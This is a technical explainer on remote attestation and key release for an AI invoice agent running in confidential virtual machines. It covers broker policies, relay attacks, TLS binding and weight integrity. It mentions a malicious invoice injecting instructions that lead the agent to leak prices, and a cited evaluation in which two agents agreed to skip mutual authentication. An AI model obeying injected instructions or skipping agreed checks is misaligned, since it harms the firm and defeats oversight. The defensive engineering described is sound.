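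At a small hosting company, the same few people may have both the administrator's password and the key to the server room. A device that costs under 50 euros can turn access to the hardware into access to the software, so it makes little sense to trust these people with one but not the other. A confidential virtual machine still protects the invoice agent from other customers on the server and from intruders who break in over the network. It mainly makes an attack by the host harder and more expensive, and the expense may be small compared with what the attacker could spend with the payment credential.

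A threat model cannot reasonably exclude physical attacks when the attacker owns the machine. Yet some blockchain networks admit any machine, wherever it is, that presents valid evidence. Chuang and colleagues tested their attack on several such systems. On BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum ecosystem, they showed that a dishonest operator could extract configuration secrets and profit from seeing other people's transactions first. On Secret, a network whose currency had a market value of 57 million dollars, all the validating machines share one master key, and attacking one machine was enough to get it.

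### Proving who looks after the machine

The verifier can stop a forger who uses a server at home by requiring proof that the evidence comes from a machine in a guarded building. The firm could collect the chip IDs of such machines itself, but a customer of a large cloud can rarely inspect the servers, so several proposals let someone else vouch for them.

*Proof of Cloud* combines the usual TDX quote with a second signed statement from a TPM, either a physical chip in the server or the provider's virtual version. The cloud provider certifies the TPM's key. A forger at home may be able to sign a quote, but has no TPM that the provider has certified. The measurements in the quote must also match the TPM's record of the same start-up, so the forger cannot simply add a statement from an unrelated cloud machine.

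The researchers built a prototype on Google Cloud with Intel TDX. The method does not yet suit an invoice agent on SEV-SNP, because SEV-SNP has no run-time registers to compare with the TPM's record.

*Proof of Cloud* requires the customer to trust the provider again, both to guard its servers and to certify only the TPMs inside them. Customers who rent ordinary virtual machines also rely on the provider's hypervisor, which runs the virtual TPM. The version for customers who rent a whole physical server measures the hypervisor, so the verifier can check it. If the link to the TPM fails, the ordinary protection of the confidential virtual machine remains. *Proof of Cloud* argues that the customer therefore loses nothing, but this is true only for customers who would have accepted the machine without proof of its location.

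TEE Anchor does not use a TPM. The organisation that manages a server reads the server's chip ID from evidence certified by the chip maker, and signs a certificate for that ID. The verifier performs its usual checks, then compares the chip ID in the evidence with the one in the organisation's certificate. Evidence signed with a key stolen from another machine fails this comparison, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to that other machine's chip ID.

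TEE Anchor covers both AMD and Intel, and it lets an organisation withdraw a certificate without waiting for the chip maker. On AMD's SEV-SNP, it needs evidence signed with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK).

Sakurai measured about 5 to 8 milliseconds per operation in the prototype, compared with 300 to 550 milliseconds for a TPM statement in *Proof of Cloud*. The difference hardly matters for a credential that the invoice agent requests once at start-up. Sakurai's other objection, that a TPM is one more component with its own vulnerabilities, is stronger. The tests measured speed, not resistance to attack, and the SEV-SNP test used a saved report on an Intel machine.

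TEE Anchor relies on the organisation that signs the certificates. Sakurai excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines, as AMD and Intel do, so someone still has to guard the servers. The certificate identifies a processor, not its location. If the organisation sells a server without revoking its certificate, the buyer can attack a machine that the verifier still accepts. Anyone who can use the organisation's signing key can also certify a server they keep at home, so a cloud operator should keep that key away from the people who administer its hypervisors.

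A certificate from a small host about its own server room adds nothing to the host's word. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate project despite the name, addresses this by having several independent organisations keep a shared register of chip IDs and locations. As Sakurai describes it, registration can require members to see the machine in person, and a majority must approve each entry. This is slower and more expensive than signing a certificate, but the firm no longer depends on the host's word alone.

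The simplest sound arrangement for the invoice agent is probably to run it in a large cloud, on an AMD processor newer than Milan, with a certificate from the operator for that processor's chip ID. This would protect the firm from someone forging evidence with a server at home, but not from a technician who has an interposer and a few minutes alone with the right server.

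## How keys are released or refused

The verifier checks the evidence that a machine is sound, and the key broker decides which secrets that machine receives. The broker releases a secret only if the verifier has accepted the machine's evidence and a policy allows that machine to have that secret.

Trustee, from the open-source project Confidential Containers, is one such broker, and NVIDIA uses it in a reference design for running AI models in containers. NVIDIA's *Attestation* lists Trustee's three services. The Key Broker Service answers requests, the Attestation Service compares evidence with reference values, and a third service stores those values. Most secrets have a three-part path, so the invoice agent's credential might be at `invoices/credential/payment`.

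### One release from start to finish

NVIDIA describes the sequence for a model provider that wants to protect its weights. With the payment credential in place of the model key, the steps are:

1. The developer builds and signs the agent's image, and the firm registers its digests with the verifier.
2. The firm encrypts the payment credential and stores it with the broker, together with a policy for releasing it.
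3. The cloud operator prepares the host, puts the graphics processor into confidential mode and starts the virtual machine.
4. A program in the guest asks the broker for the secret at its path.
5. The broker replies with a fresh nonce.
6. The guest creates a key pair and collects evidence from the main processor and the graphics processor. The evidence covers the nonce and the guest's public key.
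7. The verifier checks the evidence and returns a signed verdict.
8. The broker applies its policy to the verdict and the requested path.
9. The broker encrypts the credential to the guest's public key and sends it.
10. The guest decrypts the credential in protected memory, and the agent starts work.

A model provider would encrypt the weights in step 2, leave the encrypted file on ordinary storage, and give the broker only the key.

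In Trustee's protocol, described in *kbs attestation protocol*, the guest writes the nonce and its public key into a short document, and the hardware evidence includes the document's hash. The broker uses a cookie to match the reply to its nonce. According to NVIDIA's *Early Access*, the program that collects the evidence also puts the graphics processor into the "ready" state. CENSUS found that the processor would do no work unless it was in that state.

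With containers, the firm also needs to check the "agent policy". The host manages containers by sending requests to a program inside the guest, and this policy limits which requests the program accepts. (The "agent" here is that program, not the invoice agent.) The host supplies the policy at launch, and the evidence contains its hash. If the firm's release policy doesn't check that hash, an administrator could start the approved image with a lax agent policy, wait for the credential to arrive, and then request a command line inside the guest.

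### The default policy is too weak

Trustee uses two policies to decide whether to release a secret. The attestation policy determines how the verifier judges the evidence and gives a verdict in one of four tiers: affirming, warning, contraindicated or none. The resource policy determines which secrets a machine with that verdict may receive.

Confidential Containers' *Policies* explains that the default resource policy allows every request unless its evidence comes from the sample program that fakes evidence for testing. The default therefore ensures that the request came from some trusted execution environment, but doesn't check what runs there. The administrator's edited invoice agent also runs in a genuine confidential virtual machine, so it would get the credential. NVIDIA correctly writes that Trustee by default refuses clients without valid hardware evidence, but readers could easily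 mistake this for a stronger guarantee. The "permissive" profile in Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* allows all requests, though Red Hat intends it only for development and testing.

A stricter built-in policy requires an affirming verdict but still does not check the path, so a machine running any approved image could fetch any secret. If the firm also had an approved agent for answering customers' emails, that agent could fetch the payment credential.

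*C8s* (2026) presents a version of Kubernetes, a common system for managing containers, that runs on confidential virtual machines. Its broker releases a secret only if the virtual machine has an approved launch measurement and recent enough firmware, the container image is on a signed list, and a rule permits that secret for that combination of machine and image.

The condition about the container image matters when several programs share one virtual machine. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that all containers on such a machine have the same attestation, because the launch measurement can't cover containers that start later. If the broker checked only that measurement, any program on the machine could fetch any other program's secrets.

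### A policy for the invoice agent

Suppose the firm runs the invoice agent alone in a virtual machine, with direct boot, so that the launch digest covers the kernel. Its policy could be:

```
Refuse unless every line is true:

  requested path        = invoices/credential/payment
  CPU report            has a valid signature and AMD certificate chain
  CPU report            contains the nonce for this request
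  CPU report            contains the hash of the guest's public key
  launch digest         is on the list for "invoice agent, version 7"
  guest policy          forbids debugging by the host
  each firmware version is at or above its minimum
  GPU report            is present, valid and tied to the same nonce
  GPU confidential mode = on

If all are true, encrypt the credential to the guest's public key.
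```

In Trustee, the first line would belong to the resource policy and most of the others to the verifier. Five starts of the agent give these results:

| Start | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correct image on a sound machine | Release | Every line is true |
| Altered kernel | Refuse | The launch digest is not on the list |
| Evidence replayed from yesterday | Refuse | The report contains yesterday's nonce |
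| Outdated firmware | Refuse | A firmware version is below its minimum |
| Graphics processor outside confidential mode | Refuse | The last line is false |

The altered kernel fails the check only because the digest covers the kernel. On Google Cloud's SEV-SNP machines, the digest does not cover the kernel, so the same policy would release the credential. The firm would need to add a line to the policy for the kernel's measurement.

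A machine with outdated firmware may be running the right image for an honest operator, but its report could also have been forged with the old firmware's signing key.

The graphics processor matters even though the payment credential never goes there, because the language model runs on it. An administrator who changed the model's output in unprotected memory could make the agent pay the wrong account without ever seeing the credential. The policy also has to require a report from the graphics processor. In the framework by Spina and colleagues, a missing graphics processor fails the check only if the firm has marked it as required. Otherwise the result is "not applicable" and does not affect the verdict.

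In NVIDIA's example of a refusal, the requesting program receives only the message "Access denied by policy". The broker should record which policy check failed, because an attack and a missed firmware update need different responses.

### Why the evidence must contain the recipient's public key

Suppose the evidence contained the nonce but no public key. A host administrator starts the approved invoice agent on one machine and a credential-stealing program on another. The credential-stealing program requests the credential from the broker and receives a nonce. It passes the nonce to the approved agent, pretending to be the broker, and receives a report containing the nonce. It then sends this report to the broker over its own connection.

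In a relay attack, the report that reaches the broker is true. The processor is genuine, the digest is on the list, and the nonce is the one the broker just issued. The broker therefore sends the credential over the connection on which the report arrived, and that connection ends in the attacker's program.

If the report must contain the hash of the recipient's public key, a program that steals an approved agent's report can't use it to obtain the credential. If the program sends the agent's public key with the report, the broker encrypts the credential to the agent, and the program can't decrypt it. If the program sends its own public key, the hash in the report doesn't match. To get a matching report, the program would need the approved agent to request one containing the hash of the program's key.

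The agent's code must therefore never put arbitrary data from a caller into an attestation report. If the image included a service that did this, the relay attack would work again, even if every measurement were correct. Whoever approves the image should check for such a service.

*vTPM Remote Attestation on Confidential Virtual Machine* (Zhang, 2024) gives sample code for a small server on Google Cloud that releases a secret. Google's attestation service checks the evidence and issues a signed token. The server then checks the token's signature and expiry, and whether two fields identify an AMD confidential virtual machine on Google Cloud. It does not check a nonce, a public key or a measurement of the image.

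Any such machine that could reach the server would get the secret, even if it belonged to another customer, and so would anyone who copied an unexpired token. These omissions are harmless in a tutorial whose secret is a test sentence, but a firm should not use this code to protect a payment credential.

### Binding evidence to a connection

Programs usually exchange evidence and secrets over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that also protects web traffic. During the handshake that opens a connection, the server proves that it holds the private key for its certificate. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that a valid certificate and valid evidence are not enough if they belong to different endpoints.

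Spina and colleagues set seven requirements for connecting the two. Their framework has a client checking a server in a trusted execution environment, while in the invoice example the broker checks a guest that asks for a secret. The logic is the same, with the broker as the party that checks:

| Requirement | What it demands | What it means for the payment credential |
|---|---|---|
| TB-1, key commitment | The evidence commits to the connection's public key | A thief cannot attach the agent's evidence to another key |
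| TB-2, freshness | A nonce, a trusted short-lived timestamp or a hardware counter shows that the evidence is new | Yesterday's evidence fails |
| TB-3, verification | The checking party compares the key in the evidence with the key in use, and rejects a mismatch | The broker must make the comparison, since the field alone protects nothing |
| TB-4, pinning | The checking party should accept only that certificate for the rest of the session | Nobody can substitute another endpoint after the check |
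| TB-5, key protection | The implementer discloses how the guest protects its private key | The firm can judge how easily an attacker could copy the key |
| TB-6, timing | The implementer discloses whether evidence arrives during or after the handshake | The firm can look for known relay attacks |
| TB-7, status | The endpoint should let others query its current attestation status | The firm can check the machine again later |

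The last requirement is only advice. The sixth exists because a working group of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, formally proved that some methods of putting evidence inside the handshake allow relay attacks. Spina and colleagues report that sending evidence after the handshake is secure against these attacks, but only if the TLS connection runs unbroken between the two parties.

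Companies often put a load balancer in front of a service to distribute requests among several machines. Some load balancers end the TLS connection themselves and open a new one to the machine behind them. The checking party then receives the load balancer's certificate, whose key does not match the one the evidence commits to. Spina and colleagues recommend load balancers that forward the encrypted traffic without opening it. Where that is not feasible, the two parties can agree on a second layer of encryption inside the connection and bind the evidence to that layer's key. The invoice agent's broker does something similar when it encrypts the credential to the guest's public key, so an intermediary receives only ciphertext.

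TLS also has a shortcut for resuming an earlier connection. A resumed connection relies on the first one's evidence, which may be long out of date. One form of the shortcut also lets an attacker record the opening message and resend it to a different machine. Spina and colleagues require implementers to turn this form off or to demand a full handshake when they need attestation.

Sources differ on how easily the guest's private key could leak. An attacker with the key could pose as the guest from another machine, and the hash in the old evidence would still match. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* treats this as a realistic threat and proposes TLSLatch, which binds evidence to the current connection without changing the application. Sakurai argues that, under his assumptions, such a leak requires a physical attack. Those assumptions seem too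 optimistic for the invoice agent, because a bug in its software could also expose a key in ordinary guest memory. Generating a new key pair at each start, as in *CVM-Store*, at least makes a stolen key useless after the next restart.

There is no settled standard for expressing the link between attestation evidence and a key. *Integration of Remote Attestation with Key Negotiation and Key Distribution mechanisms* (Xia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an Internet draft, proposes a common field that joins the attested environment, its public keys and a session identifier.

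### What each secret protects

The invoice agent may need four kinds of secret, and a refusal has different effects for each:

| Secret | What refusal prevents | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Disk key | An altered system reads the firm's invoices and payment records | Nothing, because it cannot start |
| Model weight key | Someone copies the provider's model | Start, but without its own model |
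| Payment credential | An unapproved program spends the firm's money | Read invoices and prepare payments for a person to approve |
| Short-lived workload identity | A program poses as the invoice agent to the firm's other services | Work that needs no other service |

IONOS's *Attest a Confidential VM* describes a design in which the initial ramdisk requests the disk key before the operating system starts. If attestation fails, the virtual machine halts. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a compute network, Targon, that gives each virtual machine its own random disk key, so a key released by mistake opens only one disk. Targon calculates the machine's expected measurement in advance and stores it with the key.

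The guest must also check that it is connected to the real broker. Otherwise, the host could impersonate the broker and supply a disk containing its own software and the matching key. The launch digest would still be correct, because in this design it covers the kernel and ramdisk but not the encrypted disk. The host's software could then use valid evidence to request the payment credential from the real broker. The firm can prevent this by putting the broker's public key in the measured ramdisk.

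Encryption does not stop the host from restoring an old copy of the disk. An agent that pays invoices might then find last week's list of paid invoices and repeat every payment it has made since. *CVM-Store* uses a trusted counter service outside the machine to reject cloned and restored copies.

**Model weight key.** The threat may come from the firm itself. Confidential AI gives the example of a developer who licenses a model to a customer but doesn't want the customer to copy it. The customer stores the encrypted weights, and the broker gives the key only to a specific version of the program that serves the model. The broker refuses the key if that program is started with different arguments, since one of them might make it write the weights to a file.

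**Payment credential.** This is the easiest secret to withhold because the agent remains useful without it, so the firm can set a stricter policy for it than for the disk key. If a firmware update is a day late, for example, the firm might release the disk key but withhold the credential and have employees approve payments by hand. Releasing the disk key would expose the invoices to anyone who could exploit the old firmware, so it makes sense only if a delay would do the firm more harm than a leak.

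*C8s* describes long-lived credentials as a poor fit for direct release by its broker. It keeps them in an ordinary secrets manager, behind a proxy that runs inside the trust boundary. Programs identify themselves to the proxy, which arranges access to the stored secrets. The firm could also have a proxy submit the payments, so that the agent never holds the credential. A flawed agent could still request a bad payment, but it could not write the credential into a log.

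**Workload identity.** SPIFFE is a standard for giving programs signed identity documents, which they show to one another in place of passwords. SPIRE, software that implements it, issues and renews these documents. The invoice agent could use one to prove its identity to the purchase-order database.

A SPIFFE document does not by itself show that its holder started from an approved image. Spina and colleagues note that SPIRE's own checks use information about the platform and how it scheduled the program, and they do not accept those checks as a substitute for hardware evidence. They suggest issuing and renewing the document only while the machine passes attestation, and they limit this use to services within one deployment. An outside party such as the payment service would still need evidence bound to its own connection.

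### Who makes the decision

Cloud operators, hardware vendors and customers can each run part of the release process. The arrangements differ in who checks the evidence and who has the last word:

| Arrangement | Who checks the evidence | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, in Zhang's tutorial | Google's attestation service | The customer's server |
| Targon | Intel's service | Intel's key broker, under conditions that Targon sets |
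| IONOS | The customer's service | The customer's service |
| *C8s*, wrapped mode | The broker, then the customer's service | Both must agree |
| *C8s*, direct mode | The broker checks the guest, and the customer's key service checks the broker | The broker, for each guest |

IONOS refuses to run the attestation service for its customers, because it would then control the release of their keys. Customers who want attestation must therefore run the service themselves and keep it available at all times. IONOS also lets customers use confidential virtual machines without an attestation service, but they then have no proof of what started.

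In Google's arrangement, the customer decides whether to release the key, but the customer's server relies on Google's description of the machine unless it also checks the underlying evidence.

A customer's own broker helps little if the evidence it checks depends on the cloud operator. *SoK* (2025) examined Azure's confidential container groups, which let customers specify the container layers that may run. Azure supplies the virtual machine that enforces this specification, but the machine's code is closed, so customers cannot verify it and have to trust Azure even if they run their own broker.

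In the wrapped mode of *C8s*, the customer's service checks the guest's evidence again and encrypts the secret to the guest's public key. The broker handles only ciphertext, so an intruder there cannot read the secret. According to *C8s*, the direct mode exists because cloud key services can commonly release a key to an authenticated client but cannot encrypt it to an externally supplied public key. In this mode, the secret passes through the broker's protected memory in plaintext, and an intruder in the broker could copy it.

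For the payment credential, the firm should either run the verifier and broker itself, outside the cloud where the agent runs, or use the wrapped mode. A company with no one to maintain such a service might reasonably accept the cloud operator's, but that would protect it mainly against outsiders and other tenants.

### When the verifier or broker is down

The attestation service must approve every start, so a virtual machine that can't reach it does not finish starting. IONOS warns that the virtual machine has to make this connection from its initial ramdisk, before any private network is available. A firewall change at the firm could therefore keep the invoice agent off after a routine restart.

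An outage affects machines that are already running less. In *C8s*, an outage of the broker stops new containers from joining, but existing ones continue until their certificates expire. Spina and colleagues recommend that a SPIFFE document last no more than two or three attestation intervals, and their default interval is 60 seconds. With those settings, an outage of more than about three minutes would cut the invoice agent off from the firm's other services, even though nothing was wrong with the agent. Longer lifetimes would keep the agent connected through longer outages, but would also leave a compromised agent with a valid identity for longer.

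*C8s* runs at least two copies of its broker, each able to work alone. The signing key exists only in their protected memory, so it is lost if they all fail at once. The operator must then attest a new broker by hand and every container gets a new certificate, which is inconvenient but causes no permanent loss.

### Updates that lock out their own machine

A kernel update changes the measurement, so a machine that updates itself and restarts may fail the check. IONOS recommends registering the new measurement before the restart. Its reference software, SNPGuard, also lets the running virtual machine submit its updated files to the attestation service, which registers them for the next start.

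The shortcut is convenient but risky for the invoice agent. An attacker who took over the running machine might be able to register a kernel with a back door, which would then pass attestation at every later start. The firm would also lose the separation between the person who builds an image and the person who approves it. The firm should keep approval outside the machine, even if this slows updates.

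A rule that requires the newest version can fail even if the machine has not changed. In Google's Confidential Space, a prepared system image for running containers, a release keeps the label LATEST for about a month, according to Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions*. If a policy requires that label and Google publishes a newer image, a long-running program can fail when it next renews its token. Google therefore advises against requiring the label for such programs.

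### Recovery access

If the broker's storage fails and no other copy of the disk key exists, the invoice agent's payment records are lost. The firm therefore needs a recovery copy of the disk key. It doesn't need one of the payment credential, because the payment service can issue a new credential.

A recovery copy of the key can also be used to bypass attestation. If an employee can use it to start a machine that failed its check, a host administrator has a reason to make machines fail and wait for a hurried employee to use the copy. It is safer to store the copy offline, require two people to retrieve it, and use it only to read the disk on hardware the firm controls.

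Spina and colleagues recommend replacing a machine that fails attestation instead of repairing it. The replacement must complete the whole procedure before it receives any keys, and it inherits none from the failed machine. For a group of machines, they advise automating replacement, with human involvement depending on how serious the failure is.

### When stopping is dangerous

A late payment to a supplier is usually a nuisance, so the invoice agent's broker can refuse whenever there is doubt. That policy is too risky for some other systems. *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*, Trzupek's presentation for the security company DigiCert, gives the example of a diagnostic model in an MRI scanner. A model that shuts down when it detects tampering may be desirable in an office but could be a hazard while a patient is in the machine.

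Trzupek proposes checking at start-up, when releasing keys, and between procedures, with a safe reduced mode if a check fails. This is sensible, though the presentation gives no clinical results. One risk is that a scanner compromised during a procedure would keep running until the procedure ended. Whether that is better than stopping the scanner mid-procedure depends on what the compromised software could do to the patient.

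Industrial controllers have a similar problem even when every check passes. Spina and colleagues warn that collecting evidence must not delay software that controls equipment in real time, and they recommend scheduling the collection outside the time-critical work.

The invoice agent has a milder version of the problem when it pays invoices in batches. If it loses access partway through a batch, some suppliers go unpaid, and a careless restart could pay others twice. The firm can avoid this by requiring the check before each batch and letting any batch that has started finish.

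## What counts as the identity of an agent

The broker's policy for the payment credential accepts digests that belong to "invoice agent, version 7". With direct boot, each digest identifies the firmware, the kernel and, through the dm-verity root hash, everything on a read-only disk. The agent also depends on data that may be stored elsewhere, such as a language model of many gigabytes, a list of invoices it has already paid, and the invoices that arrive each morning. If someone replaces a model stored outside that disk, the digest does not change, so the broker's policy still accepts it as version 7.

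The firm can treat a changed agent as a new one if it would want to decide again whether to hand over the key. A new kernel meets this criterion because a flawed kernel could expose the credential, even though the change has no effect on which invoices get paid. Adding an entry to the list of paid invoices changes what the agent does next, but it doesn't make the agent a new one, since nobody wants to approve the agent again after every payment.

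What counts as an agent's identity can depend on the key being released. A new system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) may change whom the agent pays, so it matters for the payment credential. It matters much less for the key to the model's weights, as long as the runtime prevents the model from accessing the weight file.

### Nine parts and when to check them

The launch digest or a boot register covers each part measured at boot. If a part is measured on loading, software that is already running hashes it just before using it. Encryption with an integrity check can detect changes to data that the host stores. Some parts have contents that nobody can fix in advance.

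| Part | What a harmful change could do | How the firm can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Expose the credential to the host | Measure at boot |
| Control loop | Skip the comparison with purchase orders | Measure at boot, through dm-verity |
| System prompt | Tell the agent to pay everything under 10,000 euros | Measure at boot if it is in the image, otherwise on loading |
| Model weights | Make the model misread invoices from one supplier | Check during decryption |
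| Adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model | The same, with a much smaller file | Measure on loading or check during decryption |
| Tool list | Add a tool that sends invoices to a stranger | Measure at boot if the list is fixed, otherwise on loading |
| Guardrail settings, such as filters and payment limits | Raise the amount that needs a person's approval | Measure on loading |
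| Stored memory | Make the agent forget which invoices it has paid | Check integrity and age; the contents are not fixed in advance |
| Retrieved documents | Supply a false account number | Fix the list of sources, or hash an unchanging archive; new invoices are not fixed in advance |

If the prompt is part of the image, every edit to it requires a new build and a new digest for each configuration. The runtime can avoid this by measuring the prompt when it loads it. On TDX, the runtime can hash the prompt file and extend RTMR3 with the result. SEV-SNP has no such register, but the runtime can put the hash in the document whose own hash goes into the attestation report. In both cases, the runtime must load the prompt before it requests the credential, or the broker's decision won't cover the prompt.

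Spina and colleagues warn that AI software often uses interpreted languages such as Python, in which a program may load or generate code while it runs. IMA, the Linux feature that hashes files as they load, works best for compiled programs and fixed files and may miss scripts that load dynamically. A dm-verity disk covers every script stored on it, but not code that the language model writes during a task.

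*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) proposes, as a speculative idea, fixing the tool list when the agent starts and including it in the measurement. The evidence would then show which tools the agent had for that session and that they were unchanged since signing. It would rule out other tools only if the measured runtime refuses any tool not on the list.

Kurtz and Krawiecka also describe a "composition problem", in which tools that are harmless separately become dangerous together. The invoice agent might have one legitimate tool for reading purchase orders and another for emailing suppliers. Instructions in a malicious invoice could cause the agent to email the firm's negotiated prices to a competitor. Each tool's hash would still be correct, so whoever approves the list has to consider the combinations.

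Encryption can show that a guest with the right key wrote a stored memory record, and a trusted counter can show that the record is the latest. But if a fraudulent invoice led the agent to store a false account number, that number passes both checks.

### Weight files above 100 gigabytes

Model weights are the numbers that a model learned in training. According to Spina and colleagues, weight files can exceed 100 gigabytes, and hashing them in full at boot would cause an unacceptable delay. Bodea and colleagues needed 15.6 seconds to attest a model on their test server. If this was the model from their main tests, which has 8 billion weights of about one byte each, then at the same rate a 100-gigabyte file would add about three minutes to every restart.

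Spina and colleagues therefore treat weights as data instead of executable code and check them through authenticated encryption, which works as follows:

1. The model provider encrypts the weights with a secret key. The encryption also produces a tag, a short value that depends on the key and on every byte of the encrypted data.
2. The host stores the encrypted weights and the tag.
3. The key broker releases the key to the guest after attestation.
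4. The guest decrypts the weights and recalculates the tag. If the two tags differ, it rejects the data.

The guest has to read and decrypt the file anyway, so the check needs no separate pass through 100 gigabytes. The most common method, AES-GCM, can process at most about 69 gigabytes as one message, so a larger file has to be split into pieces, each with its own tag. The guest must also check that no piece is missing or out of order.

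A matching tag proves that someone with the key encrypted exactly these bytes. Spina and colleagues call this assurance equivalent to that of a hash. They are right about a host that doesn't have the key, since it cannot change the weights without detection. But a hash identifies one file, while a tag identifies only a holder of the key, and this makes a difference in two cases:

- **Old weights.** If the provider encrypts two versions of the model with the same key, the host can substitute the old version and its tag will still match. A separate key for each version prevents this.
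- **A compromised guest.** The guest needs the key to decrypt the weights, and the same key can encrypt. An attacker who takes over the guest could alter the weights, encrypt them again and leave a file that passes the check at the next start.

Spina and colleagues recommend recording the resulting digest as attestation evidence, which helps in both cases. The firm could release the payment credential in a second step, after the guest has loaded the weights and reported a digest that the firm has approved.

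Another option is to store the weights on a read-only dm-verity disk, so that the root hash identifies the exact weights from the start. But every new model version then changes the launch digest, and dm-verity does not hide the weights from the host, so a provider that wants secrecy still has to encrypt them.

None of these checks shows that the weights are good. Forough and colleagues point out that a model poisoned during training will still pass attestation.

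### MITRE's controls for weights, documents and guardrails

The framework by Spina and colleagues at MITRE has four AI controls in its "image layer", the layer concerned with which software and files a machine has loaded:

| Control | What the evidence contains | How the verifier checks it |
|---|---|---|
| AI-L2.1, weight integrity | A digest of the encrypted weight files | Authenticated decryption, with a key released after attestation |
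| AI-L2.2, provenance | A signature over a list of the weights, tokenizer and configuration | Against the model publisher's signing key |
| AI-L2.3, document sources | A signed list of permitted databases and of hashes of document collections | Against the approved baseline |
| AI-L2.4, guardrail settings | A hash of the system prompts, filter rules and safety policies | IMA hashes the files on loading, and the verifier compares the hashes with the baseline |

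AI-L2.2 covers more than the weights because other files also affect the output. The tokenizer, for example, divides text into the units the model reads, so an altered tokenizer could make the model misread an amount even if the weights were intact. As with software, an old model with a known flaw still has a valid signature.

An entry in AI-L2.3 can be a hash of a document collection, which fixes the collection's contents, or a database address, which fixes only where the agent looks. A hash would suit the firm's written rules for approving payments. The purchase-order database changes daily, so the firm can list only its address, and if an employee enters a false order there, no measurement changes. The firm can add sources within any restrictions the platform vendor sets.

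For AI-L2.4, Spina and colleagues recommend keeping guardrails in separate files. If the payment limit is written into the agent's code, the digest of the whole container image covers it, so the verifier cannot distinguish a new limit from any other change. With a separate file, the firm can approve a new limit without rebuilding the agent. Whoever can change that file's reference value then controls the limit, so they should not also deploy the agent.

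### Models and tools on other machines

Many agents use a model through a provider's service instead of running their own. The agent's measurement can then cover the service's address, the model's name and the code that sends the request, but not the model itself. The provider could change the weights without changing the name.

A sample identity document for a trading agent in *VET Your Agent* (2025) illustrates this limit. It contains a SHA-256 hash for the agent but identifies the model only by name, as "gpt-4o-2024-05-13". The paper describes trusted execution environments as well suited to agents that run open models or tools locally, where the measured machine can also hash the model.

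The provider can produce evidence about its own servers. The invoice agent would act as a verifier and check that evidence before sending any invoices. If the weights are secret, the firm cannot calculate their hash and has to accept the provider's statement of the correct value. The evidence would still show whether the model had changed since yesterday.

Other methods try to prove which model produced an output. *AI Identity* (2026) describes one called SVIP and contrasts it with a trusted execution environment, which proves what code is running. *VET Your Agent* recommends cryptographic proofs of a whole computation for local tools and smaller models, but not for models with billions of weights. Several parties could instead repeat the computation and compare results, but this works only if most of them are honest and the computation gives the same result each time.

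The check on a remote service belongs in ordinary measured code rather than in instructions to the language model. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe an evaluation by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which two agents had a policy of authenticating each other but, in one run, agreed to skip the check in one direction.

Remote tools raise the same problem. Forough and colleagues describe a single-agent design in which the runtime, local memory, credentials and policy checks are inside one attested machine, while document stores and tools are outside it or only partly covered. They note that a tool may return harmful instructions or false information even if its server provides valid evidence. When both the model and the tools are remote, the firm releases the credential to a runtime that will act on whatever certain addresses send back. The firm can reduce this dependence by putting the most important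 rule, for example that no payment may exceed the matching purchase order, in the measured control loop.

### Omega: many agents in one virtual machine

Giving each of thousands of agents its own confidential virtual machine takes a lot of time and hardware. Bodea and colleagues measured a boot time of about 18 seconds per machine. They also report that SEV-SNP limits a server to about 500 of these machines, so 10,000 agents would need at least 20 servers.

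The researchers simulated 12 hours of work on 64 servers, with 10,000 agents and about a million requests. They took the timing of the requests from real Azure traffic and assigned the requests to agents at random. With one confidential virtual machine per agent, the median request waited 1.8 seconds for its agent to be scheduled, twice as long as with ordinary containers. The slowest 1% of requests waited more than 38 seconds, a threshold 22.5 times as high as with containers.

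Their system, Omega (December 2025), puts many agents in one confidential virtual machine and uses three of SEV-SNP's privilege levels:

| Level | What runs there | What protects it from the agents |
|---|---|---|
| VMPL0 | A small monitor with a vTPM | The processor |
| VMPL1 | The agent platform and the orchestrator, which starts agents and checks their tool calls | The processor |
| VMPL2 | The agents and the language model service | Page tables that the platform controls |

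Page tables determine which memory a program can reach. The hardware levels therefore protect the platform from the agents, but software on the platform protects the agents from each other, because SEV-SNP has only four levels, too few to give each agent its own. An agent has no direct access to the network or the disk and must ask the platform to send or store anything. The language model service keeps the weights and adapters in its own memory, where the agents cannot read them.

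The invoice agent could share such a machine with the agent that answers customers' emails. If a malicious email took over the email agent, the page tables would still stop that agent from accessing the payment credential, unless the attacker also found a flaw in the platform.

### Differential attestation

Measuring the whole platform and model again for every request would take too long, so Omega measures the fixed parts once and then only what is new. Bodea and colleagues call this three-phase process differential attestation.

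1. **Start-up.** The secure processor measures the monitor. The monitor loads the firmware, and the firmware loads the platform. Omega records the hashes of both in the vTPM and compares them with reference values in the monitor, and the boot continues only if they match. The platform also attests the graphics processor.
2. **Platform attestation.** The user sends a nonce. The platform returns an attestation report that covers the nonce, the hash of the graphics processor's report and the hash of a new public key. After checking the evidence, the user agrees on a shared encryption key with the platform. This happens once per user.
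3. **Agent execution.** The user sends a request with a policy and a new nonce. On first use, Omega fetches and measures the agent's code, model, adapters and policy, and keeps the hashes in protected memory. After the run, it measures the input, the user's policy and the result, and combines these hashes with the stored ones in a report.

The time saved depends on how often the fixed parts are reused:

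| What Omega measures | Time | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | 8.3 seconds | Once |
| Model | 15.6 seconds | On first use |
| Agent | 1.6 seconds | On first use |
| Input and output | About 0.2 seconds | For every request |

If the invoice agent handled 100 invoices as separate requests, measuring everything for each one would take about 43 minutes. Measuring the fixed parts only once would reduce the total to about 46 seconds.

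Bodea and colleagues modelled the protocol in the Tamarin Prover, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols. Tamarin proved that a user who completes platform attestation shares a secret key with a valid Omega machine. It also proved that if a user accepts the final report, such a machine computed the result with the required application, model and policy, and the attacker knows neither the request nor the result. The proof assumes that the hardware's attestation works and that the connection to the store of agent images is secure. It covers the protocol's design and does not rule out bugs in the code.

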